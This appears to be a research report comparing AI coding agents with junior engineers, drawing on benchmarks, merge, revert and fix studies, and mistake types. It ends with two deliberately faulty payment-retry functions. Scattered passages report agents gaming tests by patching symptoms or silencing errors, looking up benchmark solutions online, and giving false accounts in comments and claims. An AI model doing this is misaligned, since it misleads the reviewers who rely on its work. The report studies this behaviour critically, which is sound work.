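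Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that incomplete work could pass. The engineers assigned this fault to 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, more than any other fault. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can contribute at most 70 points to a score. The leading models scored 80.3%, so at least ten points would have come from broken tasks, where a pass is poor evidence of good work. A team can't rely on a score like this to choose an agent unless it knows how well the tests match the tasks.

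### FrontierCode and its versions

FrontierCode, which Cognition released in June 2026, is meant to measure directly whether a maintainer would merge an agent's work. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. According to Lu and colleagues, the instructions are deliberately short, about a third the length of those in SWE-bench Pro, because an agent should be able to work out the rest from the project, as a human contributor would.

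The grading covers six things:

- whether the change solves the problem;
- whether it breaks anything else;
- whether it passes the project's build and style checks;
- whether the agent's own tests would have caught the original fault;
- whether it leaves unrelated code alone;
- whether it is readable and follows the project's conventions.

Programs check whatever they can, and an AI model judges matters such as readability. For each task, the maintainer also decides which criteria are "blockers", which a solution must meet to be merged. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, so a solution that meets every blocker but misses other criteria worth 15% of the weight scores 85%.

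The average score therefore cannot exceed the share of solutions that clear every blocker, and it is usually lower. If an agent scores 45.5% overall and its passing solutions average 85%, about 54% of its solutions cleared every blocker. A FrontierCode score is a conservative estimate of how often a maintainer would have no decisive objection.

In June, the best model was Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. That works out to about 87% on the easiest 50 and 55% on the middle 50, though only approximately, because Cognition reported each result at whichever reasoning setting gave the best score. The agent would look dependable to a team that gave it only the easiest third of the tasks, and nearly useless to one that gave it the hardest third.

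Cognition has since revised the benchmark twice. Version 1.1 gives a score of zero to runs in which the agent looked up the solution online, according to *FrontierCode 1.1*, a description by the research organisation Epoch AI. Version 2.0, from October 2026, is considerably harder. Cognition drew the tasks from 55% more projects and added 43% more blockers, and the reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. The new criteria also put more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the instructions point out a bug in one part of the program and a similar part contains the same bug, the agent is supposed to fix both.

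Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on version 2.0, at 45.5%. GPT-6 Astra fell from 53.3% on version 1.1 to 42.8% on version 2.0, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The models' scores were much closer on the easier version 1.1, which suggests that the weaker models struggle mainly with larger changes and unstated requirements.

FrontierCode has no human baseline like METR's 68%, and human contributors might score well below 100%. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition's checks often found unhandled edge cases in those merged changes. Some human work that maintainers accepted would probably fail this grading.

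Cognition's commercial interest is another reason for caution. It sells an agent, so it benefits if customers believe that a good model alone isn't enough. The results don't obviously favor Cognition, since the top models belong to other companies. But Cognition keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train models on them, which also prevents outsiders from auditing the tasks as OpenAI audited SWE-bench.

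The October result is already slightly out of date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, reports improvements in coding, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra probably still fall short of a reviewer's standards fairly often. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organisation's standard for employees. But one organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, and its standard for employees may be higher than most teams' standard for juniors.

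### Acceptance in real projects

Agents look much better in records from real projects. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 567 pull requests that developers had made with Anthropic's agent Claude Code in 157 open-source projects between February and April 2025. They found these by searching for the label "Generated with Claude Code", and compared them with an equal number of pull requests that the same developers had submitted to the same projects without the label. This design is strong because it removes most of the differences in skill between people who use agents and people who don't.

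| | With Claude Code | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Share of merged requests that needed no changes | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Merged without changes, as a share of all requests | 46% | 53% |

The last row is the product of the other two and is the most useful for comparison with METR's study, in which the agents had only one attempt. Fewer than half of the Claude Code requests were merged as first submitted. But the share was only slightly higher for the developers' own requests, which supports METR's warning about comparing first drafts with finished changes. The merged requests that needed revision took about the same amount of extra work in both groups.

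The 83.8% merge rate covers only pull requests that developers chose to submit, so it can't be used as the chance that an agent will complete an assignment acceptably. Developers could discard bad results without leaving a public record. If a developer gives an agent 100 tasks, discards 40 of the results, and submits the other 60, and maintainers merge 50 of those, the merge rate is 83%, although only half the tasks produced acceptable work.

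The developers also used Claude Code for a different mix of work. In a sample of the merged requests, 18.8% of those made with Claude Code added or changed tests, compared with 4.5% of the others. For documentation, the shares were 22.1% and 14.0%, and for reorganising code without changing what it does, 24.9% and 14.9%. Much of this work is repetitive and unlikely to break anything for users, so maintainers have less reason to refuse it. Bug fixes and new features were about equally common in both groups, so easy work can't account for the whole merge rate, but it could still hide a larger gap on difficult tasks.

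Light review can also raise merge rates. Watanabe and colleagues included any project with at least ten GitHub stars, which admits very small projects. In some of them, the same person may have run the agent, opened the pull request and merged it, with nobody else reading the code. METR's maintainers had no such stake in the work and received a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, so they probably read more carefully than a busy volunteer would. METR also notes that maintainers' standards may change as agents write more of the code they receive. If maintainers respond to the extra volume by reading less closely, merge rates will rise even if the code doesn't improve.

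Some refusals have little to do with quality. Watanabe and colleagues found that maintainers mostly turned down the agent's work for reasons such as preferring another solution or finding the pull request too large. A junior engineer usually avoids both problems by talking to colleagues before starting. Someone who assigns work to an agent must first find out whether anyone else is already fixing the problem and split a large job into several small ones.

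A team that wants its own figure should count every task it gives the agent, including those that never led to a pull request. It should record separately how many results were acceptable at the first attempt and how many after comments. If it keeps the same record for its juniors on similar tasks, it will have a fairer comparison than any of these studies provides.

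## How often accepted work is later fixed or withdrawn

Some changes turn out to be wrong after maintainers have merged them. The double charge in the payment task could easily pass review and go unnoticed until a customer on a slow connection complained. When maintainers discover such a fault, they usually revert the change or merge a fix, and the project's history records both. Several research teams have used these records to compare agents' work with people's. Their results look contradictory, mostly because the teams counted different things.

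### Reverts over 90 days

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 37,623 pull requests that five agents and human developers opened in public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. For each merged pull request, the study searched the next 90 days of the project's history for reverts. The revert rate was 11.5% for people, 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Devin. GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code had rates between 10.5% and 12.5%, too close to the human rate to distinguish from it. Claude Code had only 267 merged pull requests, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 15%.

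Kraishan concludes that the choice of agent matters more than whether the author is an agent or a person. That may be right, but the method supports it only weakly. Kraishan took the file each pull request changed most, and counted the pull request as reverted if the message on any later change to that file read like a revert. As described, this method doesn't identify which change was reverted. If ten pull requests change the same file and one is reverted, the other nine may be counted as reverted too. Files that change often will therefore produce more apparent reverts, whoever wrote the code.

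The comparison also mixes different projects. All the human pull requests came from 810 projects that agents had also worked on, but at least 58% of the agents' merged pull requests came from other projects. Codex produced most of the agents' merged pull requests. If many of those other projects have a single developer running the agent and nobody else to object to its changes, Codex's low revert rate may have little to do with its code.

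Devin's revert rate may instead be inflated by the kind of projects it works on. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed 215 projects from AIDev, the public collection of agents' pull requests that Kraishan also used. Projects with code from Devin had a median of nine contributors, compared with four in the rest. Overall, 51.7% of Devin's pull requests had some of their code modified within 30 days, compared with 46.0% of people's. But in the 31 projects that contained work from both, Devin's were slightly less likely to be modified. Rahman and colleagues didn't examine reverts, but differences between projects could also explain much of Devin's 14.5% revert rate.

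### Fixes within 30 days

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for repairs instead. It took 6,774 merged pull requests from agents and 5,044 from people, also from AIDev, and searched the 30 days after each one for a merged bug fix that edited at least one of the same files. Among the agent pull requests with a full 30 days of history, 22.9% had such a candidate repair.

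A later fix to the same file may address an unrelated fault, so the researchers had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, judge whether each fix repaired something the earlier change had introduced. One researcher rechecked a sample of 60 fixes that the model had confirmed and agreed with 54. Only 4.5% of the agents' pull requests had a confirmed fix.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agent and human pull requests only for the months in which both samples were complete. Of the 2,012 agent pull requests, 3.68% needed a confirmed fix, compared with 2.34% of the 4,063 human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests as for human ones.

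Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, the odds would be 10 to 90, or 0.11. Multiplying by 1.62 gives odds of 0.18 for agent changes, so about 15% of them would need a fix (0.18 ÷ 1.18), with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 21%.

At the observed rates, a maintainer who merged 100 changes from agents and 100 from people would see only one or two extra fixes. But these rates are minimums, because the search misses faults that took more than a month to find or that nobody has noticed, as well as repairs made in a different file or as part of a larger piece of work.

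Half of the fixes arrived within a week of the merge. When two agent pull requests in the same project touched a similar number of files, the one with ten times as many commits (saved sets of edits) before the merge had about six times the odds of needing a fix.

| Author | Reverted within 90 days (Kraishan) | Confirmed fix within 30 days (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% | 5.5% |
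| Claude Code | 10.5% | 3.2% (2 of 63) |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 5.2% (8 of 153) |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| People | 11.5% | 2.3% (agents over the same months: 3.7%) |

Codex has the lowest revert rate and the highest fix rate, possibly because its users repair its mistakes rather than withdraw the work, since asking an agent for a repair takes little effort. Codex itself made 59% of the confirmed fixes to its own work, compared with 70% across all five agents. If users are repairing mistakes instead of reverting them, a low revert rate is poor evidence that the first attempt was right.

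The revert rates are also suspiciously high, since it would be odd for maintainers to withdraw 11.5% of people's changes but repair only 2.3%. When Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked their candidate fixes, about four in five turned out not to fix the change in question. If the same were true of Kraishan's reverts, the real human rate would be a little over 2%. This is only a guess, but it is closer to the human rate in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), which covers far more public projects. There, the revert rate for Claude Code's commits is 1.1%, 32% below the human rate, which must therefore be about 1.6%.

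The same study has a result that seems to contradict the higher fix rate for agents, but it counts only fixes made by people. When people fixed bugs, the previous change to the file came from an AI less often than AI's share of all changes would predict. People made 89% of the confirmed fixes to human work and 27% of those to agent work. Suppose equal amounts of human and agent work need 100 and 160 fixes. People would make 89 fixes to the human work and about 43 to the agent work, so the agent work would appear to need about half as many fixes when it needed 60% more.

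### Issues that software flags

Software can also look for faults in code before anyone notices them. CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) finds about 1.7 times as many issues in pull requests with an AI co-author as in human ones (10.83 versus 6.45 per pull request). CodeRabbit sells an AI review tool, which the article recommends at the end.

Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* reports that automated review tools classed 240 issues as critical per 100 human pull requests, and 341 per 100 pull requests with an AI co-author. However, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that only two or three human changes in 100 needed a confirmed fix within a month. Reviewers may have removed nearly all of the critical issues before merging, but it seems more likely that the tools label many issues critical that no maintainer would fix.

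CodeRabbit also counted issues per pull request rather than per line. If the AI pull requests were 1.7 times as long, equally good code would have produced the same result. In Kraishan's data, the median human pull request changed 52 lines, compared with 63 for Codex and 495 for Claude Code. However, CodeRabbit assumed that a person had written any pull request with no sign of AI, so some AI code probably ended up in the human group, which would normally make the gap look smaller than it is.

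Other tools produce very different counts. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu (2026) ran analysis software on the code before and after 302,600 commits by five AI assistants. Depending on the assistant, between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits introduced at least one issue, and 22.7% of the issues were still in the latest version of the project. Kraishan searched for suspicious security patterns and found them in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's, whereas CodeRabbit found more security issues in AI pull requests. Such counts are useful for comparing AI with people only if the same tool checked the work of both, on changes of similar size.

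### Why the results differ

One mistake in the payment task can affect each count differently. Suppose the new code generates a fresh idempotency key for every attempt, so some customers pay twice. If a review tool notices this before the merge and the author corrects it, the mistake adds to CodeRabbit's total but never becomes a fix or a revert. If nobody notices until a customer complains a week later, the team will probably merge a repair, which adds to the fix rate, because reverting the change would bring back the failed sales. If the first complaint arrives after six weeks, the mistake falls outside the 30-day count. If nobody ever complains, it is missing from every count that depends on people noticing it.

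People also revert changes for reasons other than faults, such as a change of plan. A revert rate is probably most useful for estimating how often accepted work causes enough trouble to abandon. Confirmed fixes are a better measure of how many mistakes get past review, though still an incomplete one.

None of the researchers could control who got which task, so the agents may again have had easier work, which would make them look better than they should. AIDev's labels for which pull requests came from agents are also unreliable. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) audited a random sample of 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. The agent had made all the substantive changes in 67% of them, the agent and a person had shared the work in 22%, and a person had done all of it in 6%.

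Different analyses of the same code, with the same labels, can disagree about whether AI-generated code is modified sooner than human code. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman and colleagues ran 22 versions of a comparison between Devin's code and people's code across projects. When they treated every line as independent evidence, 15 of the 22 showed that Devin's code was modified sooner. But a single commit often changes hundreds of lines in one project, and when they accounted for this, only 3 of the 22 still showed it, about as many as chance would produce. One pull request contained 42% of all Devin's lines. The result for Copilot was more consistent, with its lines about a third less likely to be modified than human lines in the same projects. They estimate that only about a quarter of modifications repair a defect, whether the code came from an agent or a person.

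### More recent evidence

The agents in most of these comparisons date from the first half of 2025, several generations behind those of December 2026. Two newer studies extend into the spring of 2026.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked every line added to 182 public projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Lines written by AI agents were about as likely as people's to be changed or deleted overall, but bug fixes changed them at a 51% higher rate. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. The difference in revert rates was not statistically significant, but the estimate was so imprecise that the rate for agents' code could have been anywhere from half to three times the rate for people's.

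The finding of extra bug fixes depends on how the researchers classified commits. Xia and Miller used rules based mainly on file types and words in the commit message, with an AI model for unclear cases. When Rahman and colleagues made a similar comparison on their own data, agents' code needed 32% fewer bug fixes when keyword rules were used to identify the fixes, and 37% more when AI models were used. Neither difference was statistically significant. The 37% increase deserves more weight because the AI models agreed with human judgements far better than the keyword rules did.

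Tran, Lewis and colleagues, who work at Google, had much better records for their 2026 paper, *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*. They studied 3.52 million changes made at a large technology company between April 2025 and April 2026. The company's tools record whether AI or a person wrote each piece of code as it is written, so the researchers didn't have to guess from labels. Among changes to C++ code, those made with AI failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human ones, but engineers reverted them only about 0.9 times as often. The AI changes were also larger, with a median of 89 changed lines against 33, which makes their low revert rate more impressive.

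This "AI" category includes autocomplete suggestions that an engineer accepted while typing, so the results don't show what happens when an agent does a whole task alone. Tran and colleagues also found that, over the year, processor use grew about 5% more for functions written mostly by AI than for human-written ones, and memory use grew about 8% more. Reverts and fixes wouldn't reveal this growth, because the code still works and nobody has an urgent reason to repair it.

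The company reviews changes centrally, and its reviewers raised almost twice as many objections that had to be resolved before merging for AI code as for people's code. Many open-source projects are less strict. Xia and Miller found that agents' code needed more later modification, relative to people's, in projects that merged more work without review, with an increase of about 6% for each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges. This is a correlation, and projects that review less may differ in other ways, but it is consistent with strict review keeping the AI's revert rate low at the company.

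Company data suggest that problems after merging become more common as AI use spreads. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, cites data on 22,000 developers from the software company Faros AI. By May 2026, incidents per pull request and bugs per developer had grown several times faster than the developers' output. But these figures track whole companies over time, so they can't separate the effect of bad AI code from the effects of hurried reviews or a larger workload.

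The best estimate is that agents' accepted work in open-source projects needs bug fixes about one and a half times as often as people's. Two teams got similar figures using different methods and mostly different months of data, although both confidence intervals come close to including no difference. There is no good evidence that maintainers revert agents' work more often in general. The newest agents may well do better, but they are too new for anyone to have followed their work for six months.

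### What this implies for juniors

"Human" in these comparisons includes everyone from first-time contributors to project founders, and nobody has separated out the junior engineers. To estimate how an agent compares with them, we need to know how much an author's experience affects the defect rate.

Older research generally found a link, but it measured a different kind of experience. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) found that parts of Windows Vista, the programming tool Eclipse and the web browser Firefox tended to have more faults when more "low-expertise" developers had worked on them, although the link was stronger in some projects than others. *Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues) found the same in Windows Vista and Windows 7. Low expertise here means having made only a small share of the changes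 to that part of the program, so a veteran visiting from another team would count as low-expertise, while a junior who had spent a year on the same part might not.

Research on individual developers is less consistent. *On Relating Technical, Social Factors, and the Introduction of Bugs* (2018) lists earlier studies in which experienced developers introduced fewer bugs and others in which they introduced more. In *Influence of Technical and Social Factors for Introducing Bugs* (2018), the share of a developer's commits that contained bugs fell with experience in most, but not all, of the projects examined. Some of the disagreement probably arises because teams give the riskiest changes to the people they trust most, so a junior engineer's good record may reflect easier work.

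A controlled experiment avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task. In one such experiment, developers wrote code with or without an AI assistant, and other developers later extended it without AI. *Echoes of AI* (2025) found no reliable evidence that using AI to write the original code made the later work slower or faster. The first developer's skill in Java affected the later work more than whether they had used AI. This suggests that human skill matters a great deal, but the participants used assistants rather than handing whole tasks to agents.

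Asking senior colleagues for an estimate isn't a good substitute. In an experiment reported in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), reviewers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when the named author was a junior rather than a senior. Telling reviewers that the author had used AI had no such effect. So a reviewer who feels that the juniors make more mistakes than the agent may be reacting partly to the job title.

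We can calculate how much worse than their colleagues juniors would have to be to match the agents. Suppose juniors write a fifth of all human changes, and 10% of all human changes need a fix. If 15% of juniors' changes needed a fix, like the agents' in the earlier example, the rate for everyone else would be 8.75%, so juniors' changes would need fixes about 1.7 times as often as their colleagues'. That is plausible for someone in their first few months and less so for someone near the end of their second year, but none of this research gives the real figure.

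A team could try to measure this by recording how many of each worker's merged changes need a fix within a month. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 15% rate and a 10% rate, at the usual 5% significance level, the team would need about 680 changes from each worker. A junior who merges five changes a week would no longer be a junior after producing that many, because it would take more than two and a half years.

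## The kinds of mistakes each makes

Two workers whose changes need fixing equally often may still need different checks, because a reviewer finds a misunderstood request and a security hole in different ways. Most of the mistakes that programmers and researchers describe in agents' work fall into eight kinds:

- Solving the wrong problem. Doernenburg (2026), in *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent*, had agents extend a Mac app that shows whether automated builds of a program have succeeded. The app worked with GitHub, and the task was to add GitLab, a competing service. The agent wrote complicated logic for an overlap between users and organisations that exists on GitHub but not on GitLab.
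- Patching a symptom. *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025) describes an agent that ran into a memory error while building a program. It raised the memory limit without looking into why the build needed so much.
- Missing validation. A program saves a customer's order, ignores the signal that the save failed, and displays "order received".
- Insecure defaults. In one of the commits that Liu examined, GitHub Copilot ran a system command with a setting that lets attackers add their own commands if any text from users reaches it.
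- Invented functions or facts. In another of Liu's examples, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant, so the program crashed. A maintainer added the definition more than three weeks later.
- Duplicated code. Doernenburg's app already had functions for building web addresses. The agent rewrote that logic in several places, often leaving out features such as an option used in testing.
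- Ignored project conventions. In *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*, a discussion on the software company Modular's forum, a contributor admits not knowing about an earlier project discussion that affected two proposed functions for capitalising text. The contributor thinks maintainers would have rejected hand-written versions too.
- Performance left unmeasured. Doernenburg's agent proposed a cache, which stores results so that a program needn't fetch them again, but could give no reason for adding it.

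A reviewer can often find missing validation and insecure defaults by reading the changed lines. The other kinds are hard to see without more information, such as the original request, the documentation, the rest of the project or a measurement. People make all eight kinds of mistake, so the comparison depends on how common each is in a junior engineer's work and in an agent's.

### The same functions written by people and by AI

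The largest comparisons come from a research group that studied functions, which are named pieces of a program that each do one job. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, took 507,044 human-written Python and Java functions from public projects and had three models write versions from the original descriptions. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, added 280,518 C functions, for a total of 787,562. Each AI function has a human counterpart with the same purpose, so the models can't look better merely by getting easier work.

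Two of the models were DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. The third was an OpenAI model, either GPT-3.5 Turbo from April 2023 (for Python and Java) or the small gpt-oss-20B (for C). The researchers scanned all the code with software that looks for suspicious patterns without running the code.

| Share of functions with at least one finding | People | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
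| Defects, Python | 55.5% | 38.7% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| Defects, Java | 34.3% | 35.3% | 69.9% | 27.2% |
| Defects, C | 45.9% | 42.4% | 49.3% | 46.0% |
| Security weaknesses, Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Security weaknesses, Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| Security weaknesses, C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

Models had both the best and worst defect rates in each language, so the rates don't separate people from AI. The types of defect differ more. In Python, 47% of the defects flagged in people's code were uses of another component's internal parts, which programmers often do deliberately. The models tended to write functions that accept an input and never use it. Qwen did this about 213,000 times in Python, against 27,000 for people. Some of that excess may come from the test itself, which gave the models the original function's list of inputs without the surrounding project,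 so the purpose of some inputs may have been unclear. In Java, people's most common defect was overly tangled logic, while DeepSeek left in about 38,000 commands of a kind normally used for debugging.

The security findings also differ in type. There were 13,419 cases where OpenAI's model wrote Python code that might let attackers run their own commands, compared with 2,243 for people. But people's Python code failed to handle unusual conditions more often, 13,157 times compared with 1,539 for the same model, so missing validation is not particular to AI.

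Cotroneo and colleagues concluded from Python and Java alone that AI code contains more high-risk vulnerabilities. In C, however, people's code had 13,565 high-severity findings and gpt-oss-20B's had 5,941, mainly because people more often wrote code that could overrun the memory set aside for data. The model's functions were also much shorter, averaging 14.5 lines against 26.4. Per thousand lines, the model's code had about 1.5 findings and people's had about 1.8, so the model had 20% fewer findings per line, compared with 56% fewer in total. The per-line comparison is fairer if the shorter functions leave out part of the job, as Improta and colleagues suspect.

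Nobody tested whether the functions worked, so one that charged the wrong amount could be counted as defect-free, while a harmless unused input counts as a defect. The human code came from published projects, where colleagues may already have corrected it, but the AI code was a first attempt.

Research on whether generated code works has produced different findings. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that the most common bugs in earlier studies affected what the code does and whether it runs stably, and it attributes many of them to content the model made up. *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes* (2024) cites research in which Codex, an early OpenAI model, made errors similar to people's on programming puzzles.

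A small follow-up suggests that some of the differences between AI's mistakes and people's have already disappeared. Improta and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, 600 tasks on which at least two of the older models had produced the same type of fault. Its functions were nearly as long as people's in Python and Java, and its code had 933 findings, against 947 for people, with similar types of defect. But 30.2% of its functions had a security weakness, compared with 22.7% of people's, and the gap was widest in Python, at 28.0% against 15.5%. The researchers chose these tasks because AI models had done badly on them, so the security gap on ordinary tasks may be smaller. Even so, the best evidence of a lasting difference between AI and people is for insecure defaults.

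### Mistakes in whole projects

Writing one function from a description is very different from an agent's usual work. An agent that runs its code will probably discover an undefined constant when the program crashes. But it can only duplicate existing code or break a convention when it works within a project.

The models in the function studies do well on short exercises: Qwen2.5-Coder solves about 90% of the tasks in a standard Python test. *Junior Architects with Shaky Logic* (Staron, 2026) summarises a harder test, which asked GPT-4o and two small models to reproduce 212 real changes to eight large projects. Success rates ranged from 0% on some projects to 60% on others. The best agents of late 2026 would do much better than these three models, but high scores on single functions didn't carry over to whole projects.

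In the projects that Liu studied, 89.3% of the issues in AI commits were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain without necessarily making it wrong. Reviewers seem more concerned with whether the code works correctly, which was the most common subject of their comments on agents' pull requests in research cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues.

Such comments could miss duplicated code. Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, examined 617 pull requests to one Python project. They converted each function into a list of numbers representing what it does, compared every new function with every existing one, and recorded the similarity score of the closest match in each pull request. The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people, where 1 means that two functions are practically the same.

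This doesn't mean that agents duplicated twice as much code, because the score isn't adjusted for the number of functions a pull request adds. A pull request that adds ten functions has ten chances of a close match, while one that adds a single function has one. The result also comes from just one project, though it fits what Doernenburg saw. Duplication causes harm when someone fixes a bug in only one copy. If an online shop has two copies of its retry code and someone corrects the idempotency key in one, the other will still charge customers twice.

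Huang and colleagues also suspect that agents tend to duplicate code by writing the same logic again in different words, whereas people often copy and paste. A text search can match pasted code, but reworded duplicates are harder to find.

Agents' attempts to make programs faster have been easier to test, because other people can run the code and time it. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, collected 1,262 performance fixes by six agents and found that only 11% included a performance test or benchmark. They reran 30 merged fixes. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three delivered less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that no test covered.

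With only 30 fixes, the true share that bring no gain could be from about 15% to 49%. All 30 also included changes to tests, which most of the agents' performance fixes lacked, so they may not be typical. People often leave performance unmeasured too. Qi and colleagues cite earlier research in which only about a third of performance reports for the Firefox and Chrome browsers included a measurement. In another comparison they cite, 46% of agents' performance pull requests described some form of validation, compared with 64% of people's. Reviewers therefore have good reason to ask both agents and people for timings.

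Maintainers' accounts suggest that agents' mistakes have become less crude. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives now involve AI. Early AI patches to SwiftTerm, which provides terminal windows for other programs, covered up symptoms and weren't worth merging. Over the past year, AI patches have come much closer to what he wants, but many agents still take the shortest path to a passing test without considering the rest of the code.

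In *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*, a discussion about the OpenStreetMap website's code, a maintainer complains that AI treats every review comment as an order and never asks for clarification or defends the original solution, even when the reviewer has only asked a question. It may also change how the code works and leave behind a function that is no longer needed, because nobody mentioned it. The maintainer says that people struggle with this too, but that AI is "ten times worse". That comparison is an impression, and part of the blame lies with contributors who paste comments into a chatbot without thinking about them. A junior engineer who doesn't understand a comment can ask what it means.

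### What beginners get wrong

Research on novice programmers is extensive, but most of it is about students. One of the largest studies, Altadmri and Brown's *37 Million Compilations* (cited in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, 2026), investigated mistakes, such as mismatched brackets, in programs students tried to compile. The compiler, which translates a program into a form the computer can run, reports many of these mistakes immediately, so they rarely reach a colleague's review.

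Employed juniors have mostly moved beyond that stage. For example, Dropbox expects their remaining bugs to be in edge cases and design. Nobody appears to have categorized the mistakes juniors make at work and compared them with an agent's, so the claim that juniors and agents make different kinds of mistakes is based on code by programmers of all levels.

AI is also a poor guide to how beginners fail. In *Synthetic Students* (2024), researchers asked GPT-4 to put student-like bugs into programs. Some were believable, such as mixing up the syntax of two languages, but others were mistakes a student would hardly make, such as writing a conditional statement with no condition. The unrealistic bugs became rare once the researchers told GPT-4 which bugs students produce. GPT-4 made these mistakes on purpose, so the study is weak evidence about its accidental ones, but a reviewer who expects an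 agent to fail like a student may look in the wrong places.

### Whether tidy code hides mistakes

Reviewers often take clumsy names and leftover notes in a person's code as signs of carelessness, and read that code more closely. Agents usually write clear names and neat comments whether or not the code is right. Many programmers therefore argue that AI mistakes are harder to spot. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,100 articles and online discussions. One argument they found is that reviewers mistake polish for safety and pay less attention.

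Improta and colleagues measured how predictable each function's structure was compared with the rest of its author's code. After adjusting for length, people's less predictable functions had slightly more defects, but the correlation was only 0.05 or 0.06, so unusual-looking code was a very weak warning sign even in people's work. For DeepSeek and Qwen in Python, the correlation was negative, at −0.18 and −0.14, because their most predictable code often repeated the same faults. Predictability isn't quite the same as tidiness, and many of these defects were minor, but the results give no reason to trust AI code because it looks orderly.

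The evidence on whether polish makes reviewers less careful is indirect. Huang and colleagues used software to classify the emotions in review comments and found less anger and disgust in comments on agents' pull requests than on people's. They suggest that reviewers may have lowered their guard. But a polite reviewer can still be thorough, and nobody checked whether these reviewers had missed the duplicated code. *scicode-lint* (2026) cites a controlled study from 2023 in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. They were judging code they had helped to write, though, so a colleague reviewing it might have been harder to convince.

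The claim is plausible but unproven. To test it properly, researchers could put the same mistake into tidy and untidy versions of a program and measure how often reviewers find it in each.

Doernenburg's experiment shows that an agent can fail at something easy after succeeding at something hard. In his first attempt, which used Claude Sonnet 3.5, the agent identified that GitLab organises its data differently from GitHub and wrote some complex Swift code correctly. It then declared an access token, a kind of password, as compulsory in places where it should have been optional. The fix was to add a question mark to each declaration. When Doernenburg pasted in the error message, the agent instead supplied an empty password, which silenced the error but would have spread the workaround throughout the code.

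His later attempt, with Claude Code and Sonnet 4.5, went better, but the agent repeatedly told him that GitLab's reply contained the address of a user's picture, when the app had to request that address separately. Experienced people make silly mistakes too, and we can't tell from one programmer's account how often agents do. Still, his experience is a good reason to read the routine parts of an agent's change even when the hard part is right.

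### Two faulty versions of the payment change

The two programs below are invented, but each contains mistakes of the kinds described above. The first is a plausible attempt by a junior engineer to retry a card payment after a timeout:

```python
def charge(card, amount):
    for i in range(3):
        try:
            return payments.send(card, amount)
        except Timeout:
            print("timed out, trying again")
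```

The junior's function tries the payment up to three times. It doesn't use an idempotency key, so if a confirmation is lost, the retry charges the customer again. After a third timeout, the function ends without raising an error, so the rest of the program may treat the sale as complete. The junior also left in a message from testing.

An agent might produce this instead:

```python
def charge_with_retry(card, amount, order_id, max_attempts=3):
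    """Charge a card, retrying after a timeout.

    An idempotency key prevents duplicate charges.
    """
    for attempt in range(max_attempts):
        key = str(uuid.uuid4())
        try:
            return payments.send(card, amount, idempotency_key=key)
        except Timeout:
            if attempt == max_attempts - 1:
                raise
            time.sleep(2 ** attempt)
```

This version looks much more professional. It waits longer after each failure, reports an error if the last attempt fails, and has a comment explaining what the key is for. But the line that creates the key is inside the loop, so every attempt gets a new key and the customer can still pay twice. The comment is therefore false, and it could easily reassure a reviewer who was worried about double payments.

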